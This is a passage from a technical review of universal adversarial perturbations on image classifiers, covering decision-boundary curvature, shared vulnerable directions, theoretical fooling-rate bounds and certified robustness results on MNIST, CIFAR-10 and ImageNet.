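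The companion study is harder to interpret because its text and table disagree on the sign of the average curvature. In the text, the average is negative near natural images and positive near adversarially perturbed ones. But the table meant to support this lists it as positive for most boundary points near clean images (97 percent for LeNet, 94 percent for NiN) and negative for most of those near perturbed images (96 and 93 percent).

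The same paper's detection algorithm helps show whether the text or the table is right. The algorithm subtracts the predicted class's score from each other class's score, the order used here, and estimates the mean curvature from random directions. It flags an image as perturbed if the result is above a threshold, then names the class with the highest positive curvature as the original label. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the correct label for 92 percent of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88 percent on CaffeNet and 74 percent on VGG-19. These results would be very unlikely if the signs were reversed, so the text is most likely right, and the table either has its inequality signs reversed or uses the opposite order of scores.

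Tests of convexity give some independent evidence that decision boundaries bend away from the data. If a boundary never bent away from the images inside it, each class would occupy a convex region, and any weighted average of images with the same label would keep that label. On ImageNet networks, Fawzi and colleagues found that random averages of two images with the same label kept that label about 80 percent of the time, but averages of five or more usually did not. The boundaries must therefore bend away somewhere, though not necessarily at the points nearest to natural images.

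In 2026, Paiton and colleagues also found that mean curvature tends to be negative in networks trained without adversarial examples. They define positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards x", which could describe a boundary that bends around the input or one that bends away from it. But the limit they state for positive curvature holds only for a boundary that bends around the input, so their convention matches the one used here.

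The table puts the results side by side.

| Source | Positive curvature means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | bends around the image | positive on average along S_c |
| Fawzi and colleagues, text and algorithm | bends around the image | negative on average over all directions |
| Fawzi and colleagues, table | apparently the reverse | positive on average over all directions |
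| Paiton and colleagues | bends around the image | tends to be negative on average |
| Jetley and colleagues | bends around images outside the target class | directions of both signs |

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* uses another convention, in which curvature is positive when the boundary curves towards a chosen normal vector, wherever the input lies. Comparing its signs with those in the other conventions requires knowing which way that vector points.

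The bias is negative under the same definition that makes S_c positive, so a difference in convention does not explain the conflict. Both findings can still hold, because the bias concerns the average over all directions and S_c concerns a few selected ones. If the boundary in the CIFAR-10 example also bends away from the image equally sharply in 150 further directions, its mean curvature becomes −0.0033. The boundary then bends slightly away on average along a random direction, but the top eigenvectors of H̄ still pick out the 50 positive directions, which are unchanged.

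A slightly negative average curvature would also help to explain the results of the semi-random noise experiments. In random subspaces with 1 percent of CIFAR-10's dimensions, LeNet tolerated perturbations 10 percent longer than the law predicts. The random choice of subspace accounts for about 2 percentage points of this excess. A boundary that bends away from the image, with a radius of curvature about 800 times the distance between them, would account for the rest and roughly reproduce the smaller excesses in larger subspaces.

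### Larger and newer networks

Few measurements go beyond small networks on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they consist of one eigenvector for CaffeNet, cross-sections for three networks, and the curvature estimates behind the detection algorithm. Those estimates average over random directions, so they don't measure curvature along shared ones. They also use the Hessian at the image instead of at the boundary. Detection was less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times longer.

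Moosavi Dezfooli computed all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian of ResNet-18's training loss, averaged over 100 test images, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. A few eigenvalues were large, and further training on adversarial examples reduced them sharply. But a highly nonlinear function can have a flat boundary, so curvature of the loss does not imply curvature of the boundary.

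The loss measurements also show the overlap between slope and curvature. On CIFAR-10, the normalized inner product between the gradient of the loss and its most curved direction had an average absolute value of 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors.

Paiton and colleagues made the most detailed recent study of the boundary itself, using ResNets on CIFAR-10. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on, for up to 50 directions. They computed principal curvatures at boundary points for 50 test images, both in the full image space and within the subspaces spanned by these directions.

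Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The curvatures were more extreme in the adversarial subspaces than in random ones, which agrees with the earlier work on LeNet and NiN. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries, and had a much larger effect than changing the architecture or accuracy. Its effect was smaller in random subspaces, as one would expect if most directions were already nearly flat.

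One result from Paiton and colleagues fits the curvature explanation less well. In networks trained without adversarial examples, the mean curvature tended to be negative even within the adversarial subspaces, so the boundary generally does not bend around the image in the directions where it is closest. This doesn't contradict the existence of S_c, because they built a separate subspace for each image and did not look for directions that many images share. But it means that strong curvature in vulnerable directions cannot be taken as evidence of positive curvature.

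They also write that their method corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. Fawzi and colleagues mistakenly give the tangent projection as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, which removes the normal component only if the gradient has length 1. If their code followed the printed formula, their principal curvatures would have included second derivatives along the normal.

None of these studies measured shared positive curvature in a vision transformer or a CLIP encoder, although universal perturbations work against both.

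## The shared directions also carry the classification

Decision boundaries bend sharply along only a few directions, and many images share some of them. Jetley and colleagues studied these directions and concluded that networks separate classes along the same directions in which they are most vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### One class score along one direction

They computed curved directions separately for each class. For "frog", they took images that the network assigned to other classes, used DeepFool to move each one to the frog boundary, and averaged the Hessians there. In the most positively curved directions, the frog boundary bends around images outside the class, so a long enough step should move those images into the class. In the most negatively curved directions, the boundary bends around the frog images, so a step should move them out.

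They then tracked the class scores as they moved an image along one of these directions. For a NiN trained on CIFAR-10, one frog direction looks like faint diamond stripes. Adding or subtracting these stripes makes the network label a picture of a deer as a frog. The frog score is roughly symmetric about some point and rises steadily on both sides. Along negatively curved directions, the scores of other classes overtake the frog score. Moving along flat directions has almost no effect on any score over a wide range of step lengths.

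Curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. If a is an image's component along the direction, the class score is therefore approximately

G(a) + H(everything else in the image).

This would explain why images share the direction. The second derivative of the score along it is G″(a), regardless of the rest of the image. A step of length s adds G(a + s) − G(a) to the score. If the other scores don't change, the label changes once this increase exceeds the gap to the leading class. The same account would also explain why universal perturbations move most images to a few dominant labels, since each direction favours a particular class.

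Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* by analysing correlations between vectors of class scores. They concluded that universal perturbations contain dominant features, and that images act like noise added to the perturbations.

Jetley and colleagues suggest that the symmetry comes from natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky have opposite contrast but the same label, so a useful feature detector has to ignore the sign of the contrast. Networks trained on MNIST, where the contrast never reverses, do not always show the symmetry.

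### Accuracy with most directions removed

If the network classifies along the curved directions, it should still work on images that keep only their components along those directions. Jetley and colleagues projected images onto the span of the most positively curved directions for each class, the most negatively curved, both together, or the flattest. They measured the unchanged network's accuracy as they increased the number of directions.

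A fairly small number of curved directions was often enough to determine the network's decisions, with little difference between positive and negative curvature. The same number of flat directions preserved far less accuracy. Training and test accuracy were almost identical for the most curved directions and diverged only as flatter ones were added, so the vulnerable directions are not a product of overfitting in the usual sense.

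A linear classifier, whose boundaries are flat, would also pass this test, because projecting an image onto the span of the classifier's weight vectors leaves every score unchanged. The experiment therefore does not show that deep networks need curved boundaries to classify images.

Jetley and colleagues also measured how much of each adversarial perturbation's length lay in each subspace. They tested universal perturbations and perturbations made with DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Subspaces that preserved more accuracy also contained more of the perturbations.

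They also confined DeepFool to chosen subspaces by projecting its gradients at every step. The attack needed only small perturbations in subspaces that captured the recognizable appearance of the object, and large ones in other subspaces. On MNIST and CIFAR, the norms of the perturbations shrank as the norms of the projected images grew. Part of this relationship is automatic when one subspace contains another, because the larger subspace captures more of every image and gives the attack more freedom.

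A direction can affect the classification even if images vary little along it. In Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on LeNet, 200 shared curved directions accounted for only about 1 percent of the squared distance between two images. If a network bases its decision on such a small part of the image, a small perturbation can outweigh that part.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, ran a more demanding test of the link to classification. They gave each image in a ten-class version of ImageNet a random new label and added a perturbation that pushed an already trained network towards that label, so only the perturbation connected the image to its label. A new network trained on these images classified 74.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly when the perturbations had been computed image by image, but at most 23.2 percent when they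 were universal (chance is 10 percent).

Universal perturbations therefore carry some information about real classes, but much less than perturbations tailored to one image. This is consistent with the projection results, which concern what an existing network responds to. A new network can learn to recognize a few fixed patterns without learning much about natural images.

### What suppressing the subspace would cost

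Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed suppressing the shared curved subspace to make networks robust. If the network also classifies along the directions in that subspace, suppressing them should lower its accuracy and leave it vulnerable along whatever directions it still uses.

Jetley and colleagues tested this prediction by shrinking images and enlarging them again before passing them to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Shrinking discards fine detail and so removes many directions. They used 2,000 test images and DeepFool perturbations, which they computed for the network without the resizing and then multiplied by up to ten. All values except the image size are percentages.

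| Image side after shrinking, pixels | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original length | Twice the length | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 55.80 | 32.75 | 77.25 | 94.35 | 97.65 |
| 150 | 53.50 | 35.55 | 58.35 | 89.25 | 95.65 |
| 120 | 51.75 | 36.15 | 49.80 | 82.95 | 92.90 |
| 100 | 48.10 | 41.65 | 49.25 | 74.80 | 88.30 |

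At 100 pixels, accuracy falls by almost ten points, while the fooling rate drops to 41.65 percent and returns to 88.30 percent when the perturbation is ten times as long. The initial drop is little evidence of robustness, because DeepFool stops just past the boundary and losing even a small part of the perturbation can move the image back across it. The lengthened perturbations still average only about 380 in norm after resampling, or 1.5 percent of the average image norm, whereas random vectors of norm 2,000 fooled the closely related CaffeNet on only 10 percent of images.

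The unshrunk AlexNet perturbations had an average length of 64. Published figures for the distance to CaffeNet's boundary are either about 52 or about 500. AlexNet's image norms suggest the same pixel scale as CaffeNet's, so the average of 64 supports the smaller figure.

Shrinking images at test time is a crude form of suppression, because the network cannot adapt to it. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) separated the two cases experimentally in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, to keep only the coarsest quarter of the patterns in CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

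| Network | Ordinary training, ordinary images | Ordinary training, filtered images | Filtered training, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4 | 61.4 | 85.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 47.0 | 85.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0 | 27.5 | 89.7 |

Removing the fine patterns from the images given to an ordinary DenseNet lowered its accuracy by 66 points. Training the network without those patterns lowered accuracy by about 3 points and moved the boundary much further away along the fine directions. Jetley and colleagues were therefore right that suppression reduces accuracy, but the loss can be small if the network can learn to rely on other features. The experiment removed fine patterns in general, not the most curved directions, so it doesn't show how much the original proposal would reduce accuracy.

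### Slope and curvature select the same directions

Jetley and colleagues noticed that the directions they had found through second derivatives were also the ones that first-order attacks exploit. They therefore replaced the Hessian's eigenvectors with the singular vectors of a set of DeepFool perturbations. Projecting images onto these vectors, from the largest singular value down or from the smallest up, reproduced the earlier accuracy trends. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) similarly reports that universal perturbations on MNIST align with the top singular vectors of FGSM perturbations.

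A simple model shows why the two methods can agree. Suppose the score difference is

F = c + ½ Σ kⱼaⱼ²,

where the aⱼ are an image's components along perpendicular directions uⱼ, and they average zero and are uncorrelated across images. The second derivative along uⱼ is kⱼ. The slope is kⱼaⱼ, and its average square is kⱼ² times the average of aⱼ². The average Hessian and the second-moment matrix of the gradients therefore have the same eigenvectors. If images vary equally in all these directions, both methods also rank them in the same order of importance. A direction can therefore look important in a curvature measurement simply because the score is sensitive to it.

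The way both groups measured curvature makes this confusion more likely. Neither Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues nor Jetley and colleagues divided the Hessian by the gradient's length before averaging, so images where the score was steeper counted for more. Jetley and colleagues also did not project the Hessian onto the boundary's tangent space, so their average includes the second derivative along the normal, which is not part of the boundary's curvature.

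A score can even bend strongly along a direction while every boundary stays flat. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on two classes that alternate along a line, in clusters 10 units apart. The classes also differed slightly along a second direction, but when that difference was small enough, the network did not use it and separated the clusters along the line instead. In an idealized version, the boundaries are parallel planes between neighbouring clusters, so a step of 10 units either way along the line changes the label of 11 of the 12 clusters. Flat boundaries can therefore produce a universal perturbation that works with either sign, as curved boundaries would.

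Training results also do not separate the two properties. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), penalizing only the size of the gradient lowered a normalized measure of curvature by more than three orders of magnitude.

### Close boundaries or curved ones

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that networks create boundaries only along directions that help separate the training classes. They trained a network on 100-dimensional data in which a single direction separated two classes and the rest was noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. For a linear classifier trained on the same data, the distances were 2.5 and 193, so a boundary can be close along useful directions without being curved.

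On ImageNet and MNIST, decision boundaries were close along coarse wave patterns and far away along fine ones. To check that this came from the data, the group swapped coarse and fine patterns in every image and trained new networks, and the short and long distances largely swapped too. The architecture still has some influence. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural Anisotropy Directions* that each convolutional architecture has preferred directions, and that these characterize the features it uses on CIFAR-10.

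These experiments give a reason for boundaries to be close along shared directions, but they measured distance, not curvature. Later work suggests that curvature depends on how a network combines features. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added a simple pattern for each class to CIFAR-10 images and trained networks on single-step attacks. When the pattern was about as strong as the attack, training could collapse, leaving the network with no robustness to stronger attacks. They link this collapse to a rise in the curvature of the loss as the network combines the pattern with the images' own features. This result concerns the loss during training on attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about the boundaries of ordinary networks.

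### The best reply for curvature

Curvature still has an effect of its own when the gradient is held fixed. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) gives upper and lower bounds on the length of an adversarial perturbation, and both fall as either the curvature or the gradient grows. In one dimension, suppose that the loss has slope g and second derivative ν, and must rise by c to change the label. The required step is

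(√(g² + 2νc) − g)/ν.

With g = c = 1, the required perturbation length falls from 1 on a straight line to 0.5 when the curvature ν is 4. Doubling the slope of a straight line also halves the length, so a short perturbation alone isn't enough to tell whether curvature or slope is responsible.

Universal perturbations offer a better test, because one vector has to work for many images. In the quadratic model above, a step s along uⱼ changes F by kⱼaⱼs + ½kⱼs². The linear term helps the perturbation on some images and hinders it on others, depending on the sign of aⱼ. The quadratic term has the same sign for all images, and its magnitude exceeds that of the linear term once s exceeds 2|aⱼ|.

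For the AlexNet images, the typical component along an average direction is about 68, so at a norm of 2,000 the second term would be about 15 times the first. This ratio overstates the case for curvature, since images vary much more along coarse patterns and the quadratic model is unlikely to hold over such a long step. It still shows that a list of sensitive directions is not a full explanation, because something beyond the slope must make the same step work for images on both sides.

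Parallel flat boundaries could also do this, as the alternating clusters show. But the boundary itself bends in the cross-sections of LeNet and CaffeNet, which is evidence against that alternative, at least for the images plotted.

The distances that Paiton and colleagues measured are further evidence against flat boundaries. With ten classes, a linear classifier has at most nine independent boundary normals, so after nine perpendicular attack directions, no further perpendicular direction crosses a boundary. In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a step of length 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy from 95 percent to 2 percent along the first direction and to 10 percent along the tenth. They found 50 perpendicular attack directions for every image tested. The network's boundaries must therefore change orientation close to the images, although these directions were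 specific to each image and need not be the ones that images share.

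## Bounds that can be computed for a given network

The curvature theorem is hard to check on a real network because it depends on the exact nearest boundary point for every input. Two other kinds of bound avoid this problem. One is a lower bound on the share of inputs that small perturbations fool, computed from the network's scores and gradients. The other is an upper bound on the share that any universal perturbation below a given size can fool, established by automated proofs.

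### Viable subspaces and margins

Dohmatob and colleagues also object that the earlier theory finds universal perturbations only in a subspace that aligns with the gradients across the whole data distribution. This objection applies to the flat-boundary theorem but not to the curvature theorem.

Their alternative covers classifiers with two classes. A score f is positive for one class and zero or negative for the other, and the attacker tries to push inputs of the first class into the second. The bound needs only two quantities at each input, and a single forward and backward pass through the network supplies both. One is the direction of the gradient, η(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖. The other is the margin,

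M(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖.

The margin is how far away the boundary would be if the slope at x continued unchanged. For a linear classifier, it is the true distance.

Let Π be the projection onto a subspace V of dimension m. V is viable, with parameters α and δ, if ‖Πη(x)‖ ≥ α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, meaning that most gradients keep at least a fraction α of their length when projected onto V. The fooling rate of V at budget ε is the fraction of inputs whose label changes under some vector in V of length at most ε.

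For a linear classifier, the calculation for semi-random noise puts the boundary at distance M(x)/‖Πη(x)‖ within V. This is at most M(x)/α for all but a share δ of inputs, and therefore

fooling rate of V ≥ P(M(x) ≤ αε) − δ.

One way to find a viable subspace is to average ηηᵀ over the inputs and take the span of the top m eigenvectors. The sum s of the top m eigenvalues is the average squared length that the gradient directions keep in this subspace. The inequality behind the spectral attacks on flat boundaries then gives

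δ ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − α²).

Suppose the top m eigenvalues sum to 0.8. With α = 0.5, δ is at most 0.2/0.75, so at most about 27 percent of inputs fall outside the guarantee. If 90 percent of inputs have a margin of at most 1, a budget of 2 is enough to fool at least 63 percent of all inputs. Lowering α to 0.2 reduces the limit on excluded inputs to about 21 percent but raises the required budget to 5, and no choice of α brings that limit below 20 percent.

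The average must be computed without first subtracting the mean gradient direction, but the formula Dohmatob and colleagues give for their experiments does subtract it. The guarantee still holds, because subtracting the mean can only lower the eigenvalue sums, but the subtraction can remove the most useful direction. In a linear classifier, for example, every gradient points the same way, so subtracting the mean leaves zero, even though that direction is viable with α = 1.

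### Smooth scores and ReLU networks

For a nonlinear score, the slope changes along the way to the boundary. The first version of the theorem assumes that the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. Write p for ‖Π∇f(x)‖, the length of the projected gradient. After a step of length s against it, the score is at most

f(x) − ps + ½Ks².

This expression reaches zero if f(x) ≤ p²/(2K), and it does so at a step length of at most 2f(x)/p. For an input that meets the viability condition, that is at most 2M(x)/α, twice the length for a linear classifier. If the gradient also has length at least G for all but a share γ of inputs, then for any budget ε ≤ αG/K,

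fooling rate of V ≥ P(M(x) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ.

The limit on the budget is a limit on curvature, because the curvature formula divides a second derivative by the length of the gradient. If that length is also at least G at the boundary, the curvature is at most K/G in every direction, and the radius of curvature is at least G/K. With α = 0.5 and a margin of 1, the required budget is 4, so G/K must be at least 8.

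Some such limit is unavoidable, because if the target class fills a ball and the input lies outside it, a line in V can miss the ball altogether. But the theorem treats all curvature as an obstacle, including the positive curvature that brings the boundary closer. It gives no guarantee for an input whose gradient is perpendicular to V, where ‖Πη‖ = 0, even if the boundary bends around the input so sharply that a short step in V would cross it. The bound therefore detects vulnerability that comes from gradients aligned with V but not from curvature.

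Dohmatob and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the fooling rate when the score is a convex function, which makes the target region convex. If no gradient has more than a share α of its length in V, the fooling rate is at most P(M(x) ≤ αε). For such scores, the smooth bound is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible budget. The fooling rate can exceed the upper limit when the boundary bends around the inputs.

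The smooth version does not apply to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, because their gradients jump at creases. A second version assumes instead that the gradient changes by at most θ within a distance R of each input. The score then falls at a rate of at least p − θ, and for budgets up to R,

fooling rate of V ≥ P(M(x) ≤ (α − θ/G)ε) − δ − γ.

The 2022 preprint gives the constant as 1 − θ/(αG), which is missing a factor of α. For a perfectly flat boundary, that constant would be 1 for every viable subspace, no matter how poorly the subspace aligned with the gradients. The version published in 2023 corrects the error.

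Dohmatob and colleagues prove that very wide ReLU networks with random weights meet these assumptions, including networks in which training changes only the last layer. They also prove this for two-layer networks in the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the weights. All these proofs require the inputs to lie on a sphere. They write that they cannot yet extend the theory to fully trained networks.

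The condition on width is also far from practical. For a two-layer network with random weights, the number of inputs and the width of the hidden layer must both exceed a constant times the 80th power of the logarithm of the larger of the two. If that constant is 1, both must be at least about 10²¹⁶.

### Why a viable subspace does not give a universal vector

When V has more than one dimension, the attacker may choose a different vector in V for each input, so a high fooling rate for V does not prove that a universal perturbation exists.

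Suppose 100 images each lie at distance 1 from a flat boundary, and the normals to these boundaries are mutually perpendicular. The span of the normals is then viable with α = 1 and δ = 0, and a budget of 1 is enough to fool each image separately. But a single vector of length 2.1 has squared length 4.41, so by the earlier count for perpendicular normals it can fool at most four of the images.

Random subspaces also show this, without any special arrangement of the images. On CIFAR-10, a random subspace with a tenth of the 3,072 dimensions keeps at least 0.26 of the gradient's length for about 95 percent of inputs, whatever the classifier, even though a fixed vector drawn at random from that subspace is just random noise. Godfrey and colleagues found that attacks confined to a subset of the input dimensions became much less successful only when the subset contained less than about 10 percent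 of the dimensions.

Getting one vector from a viable subspace takes the averaging argument of the flat-boundary theorem. A random vector in V typically has a component of only about α/√m of its length along the gradient, so, as in that theorem, the perturbation must be about √m times longer. The boundary must also be flatter. For the score to fall, θ/G must be below about α/√m rather than below α, so in a 100-dimensional subspace the gradient can change only a tenth as much.

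When m = 1, V is a line, and the theorem gives a universal direction for the attacked class, though the sign can differ between inputs. In the almost-flat version, either v or −v at full length must fool at least half of the guaranteed share. The smooth version does not fix the length either, because its estimate of the score starts to rise again once the step is too long.

### Experiments on synthetic data and two digits

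Dohmatob and colleagues compared their bound with real attacks. Their synthetic inputs had 784 independent, normally distributed coordinates, one of which determined the label. They tested two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, both at random initialization and with only the output layer trained. They also fully trained a LeNet to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 8.

They first ran a gradient-based attack inside random subspaces of various dimensions, over five independent runs. The fooling rates exceeded the plotted bounds in every case. This is a demanding check because an attack may miss a successful perturbation, so its fooling rate can only underestimate the true one.

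The plotted bounds use θ = 0 and R = ∞, which reduce the formula to the one for a linear classifier. Dohmatob and colleagues justify these extreme values by saying that they work in their experiments. For the trained LeNet, the curves are successful predictions but not proven guarantees, because nobody showed that the network's gradient is constant. A proven bound would require a value of θ that holds throughout the neighbourhood of each input, and sampling gradients at a few points cannot establish such a value.

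A second experiment, closer to universal perturbations, estimated the gradient directions on 1,000 examples and used the top eigenvector as a perturbation for separate test inputs. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest in all three models, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget. This supports the idea that a shared slope can be enough to make a network vulnerable. But a two-class network has only one pair of scores to separate, whereas an ImageNet classifier has a thousand classes and many different boundaries. The published paper reports further tests on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and on adversarially trained networks, and leaves a theory for more than two classes to later work.

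### Bounded regions and uniformly distributed data

A separate theorem in the preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues does produce a single vector, and it uses no gradients. It assumes that one class occupies a compact region of d-dimensional space, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary, and that the inputs are spread uniformly over this region. The attack counts as successful on any input that the vector moves out of the region.

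The simplest case is a ball of radius 1. Shifting every input by a vector of length ε moves the whole ball, and the inputs that keep their label are those that land in the overlap between the old ball and the new one. This overlap is shaped like a lens, and it fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4). Volume scales with the d-th power of the radius, so the share of inputs left in the overlap is at most

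(1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−dε²/8).

With ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, a shift of 1 percent of the radius in any direction moves at least 85 percent of uniformly drawn inputs out of the ball. Almost all of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies very close to its surface, so a uniformly drawn input is nearly always close to the surface too.

For a region of any other shape, let R be the radius of a ball with the same volume. The Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality implies that, averaged over random shifts, no region overlaps its shifted copy more than a ball of equal volume does. Some vector of length ε therefore fools at least a share

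1 − exp(−dε²/(32R²))

of the inputs. Because the proof averages over random shifts, an attacker can draw the vector at random, without knowing anything about the classifier.

This prediction conflicts with the ImageNet experiments. The set of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 255, has the same volume as a ball of radius about 24,000, so R is at most 24,000 for any class region within it. The theorem then predicts that random vectors of norm 2,000 fool practically every input, but they fool about 10 percent of images on CaffeNet.

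The theorem is valid, but natural images do not fit its assumptions. An image drawn uniformly from all possible images looks like television static, with many pixel values close to 0 or 255. Adding a random vector of norm 2,000 changes each value by about 5, which will almost certainly push at least one of the 150,528 values out of range. Under the theorem, this counts as fooling the network even if the predicted class stays the same. Even if out-of-range values are allowed, when one of two classes occupies a bounded region, the other must extend to infinity, and the theorem does not apply to it.

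Natural images are also much less varied than static, and are often modeled as lying in a set with fewer dimensions than the space containing it. Such a set has no volume, so a uniform distribution over the class region would almost never produce a point in it. Haldar (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proves for two-layer ReLU networks that the gap between the two dimensions does not affect accuracy on data of the observed kind, but does make the networks more vulnerable to perturbations that leave the set.

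Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the uniformity assumption could be weakened to require only that the density of the data never fall below some positive level in the region. That condition would still require static to be a possible input, so it would not cover natural images either. The conference version of the paper omits the theorem from its main text.

### Certifying robustness to a shared perturbation

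The second kind of bound comes from certifying images one at a time. For a given image and a limit ε on the size of perturbations, a verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within this limit makes the network misclassify the image. The share of images for which it succeeds is the certified accuracy. A universal perturbation within the same limit cannot make the network misclassify a certified image, so the certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under any such perturbation.

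This bound is pessimistic because it allows a different worst-case vector for every image. In the example with 100 perpendicular normals, each image has its own perturbation of length 2.1 that fools it, so certifying each image separately covers none of them. But no single vector of that length fools more than four images, so at least 96 keep their labels whichever one is applied.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, built the shared vector into the proof. Exact verification is NP-hard even for one image and a small ReLU network, so they worked with bounds on the scores. Where the input of a ReLU unit could be positive or negative, they replaced the unit's function with one straight line above it and another below it. Passing these lines through the network gives, for image i and each wrong class j, a guarantee of the form

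(score of the true class) − (score of class j) ≥ aᵢⱼ·v + bᵢⱼ

for every v whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε. The verifier computes the vector aᵢⱼ and the number bᵢⱼ. If the right-hand side is positive for all wrong classes, the network classifies image i correctly under v.

Separate certification minimizes each right-hand side separately, which gives bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁. The joint method uses the same v for every image and searches for the v that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds. Suppose two images have the bounds 1 + v₁ and 1 − v₁, where v₁ can range from −2 to 2. Each bound can become negative, so separate certification fails for both images. But no single v makes both bounds negative, so the joint method certifies that at least one image keeps its original classification for every allowed v.

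The search is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each image has one binary variable that indicates whether it survives, and others that identify the wrong class with the lowest bound. For 100 images and ten classes, there are 1,000 binary variables, regardless of the size of the network. If the program encoded the network itself, the number of binary variables would be proportional to the number of units in the network.

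The table gives certified accuracy in percent for 100 random images, averaged over three runs. Adversarial training here means training on images perturbed by at most 32/255 in ℓ∞ norm on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network (data) | Training | Limit ε | Each image separately | One shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-small (MNIST) | ordinary | 8/255 | 52.3 | 63.3 |
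| Conv-4-layer (MNIST) | ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Conv-big (MNIST) | ordinary | 4/255 | 41.7 | 45.3 |
| Conv-big (MNIST) | ordinary | 8/255 | 0 | 0 |
| Conv-small (MNIST) | adversarial | 32/255 | 34.7 | 44.3 |
| Conv-4-layer (MNIST) | adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| ResNet-2B (CIFAR-10) | adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| ResNet-4B (CIFAR-10) | adversarial | 1/255 | 51.0 | 54.7 |
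| ResNet-4B (CIFAR-10) | adversarial | 3/255 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing the perturbation raised certified accuracy by up to 13 points, but it could not help where the bounds were so loose that separate certification covered no images. Based on their layer sizes, Conv-small has about 90,000 weights, Conv-4-layer about 170,000, and Conv-big about 2 million. The two ResNets have roughly 100,000 each.

The gain is only weak evidence that images share vulnerable directions. For the ordinary Conv-small at 8/255, separate certification fails for 47.7 percent of images, and one shared vector defeats the bounds for 36.7 percent, about three quarters of the images that fail separately. If the vectors aᵢⱼ pointed in unrelated directions, a single v would probably defeat far fewer. But a loose relaxation can also make bᵢⱼ negative, in which case the bound fails even at v = 0, and the published rates do not separate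 these failures from those caused by shared directions.

### From a batch of images to the whole population

A certificate for 100 images does not immediately apply to new ones. Zeng and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − ξ over the random choice of n images, the network's accuracy on the whole population under any permitted universal perturbation is at least the certified accuracy on the sample minus t, where t solves

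(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

The proof only needs to control sampling error for one perturbation, v*, the worst one for the whole population. Because v* does not depend on the sample, an ordinary concentration inequality shows that the certified accuracy under v* is unlikely to be much higher on the sample than on the population. The solver minimizes over all perturbations, so the value it reports for the sample is no higher than the sample's certified accuracy under v*.

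At 90 percent confidence, t is 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 points for 1,000. Using 1,000 images and a limit of 6/255, Zeng and colleagues certified that the ordinary Conv-4-layer classifies at least 84.73 percent of the population correctly. Adding t back gives a certified accuracy of about 88.2 percent on the sample, compared with 78.7 percent in their tests with 100 images.

More images also tighten the bound because v has less freedom to fit each one. In the example with perpendicular normals, the bound certifies only one survivor in a batch of five images, or 20 percent, but 96 percent of the full batch of 100. Xu and Singh (2024) proved the general rule in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*. If a dataset is divided into equal batches, the average accuracy under each batch's worst perturbation is never higher than the accuracy under the worst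 perturbation for the whole dataset. Batches of one image give the separate certificate.

### Relational verification and training for it

Relational verification proves statements about several runs of a network at once. Here the runs are the network's computations on different images with the same perturbation. According to Xu and Singh, two successors to the method of Zeng and colleagues give more precise bounds on worst-case accuracy under a universal perturbation. These are RaVeN (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) and RACoon (Banerjee and Singh, 2024), which refines the bounds across runs.

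Xu and Singh used relational verification to test their own training method, CITRUS. They name RACoon as the verifier in their text, but a variation on the method of Zeng and colleagues in their table captions. They certified images in batches of five, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those for batches of 100.

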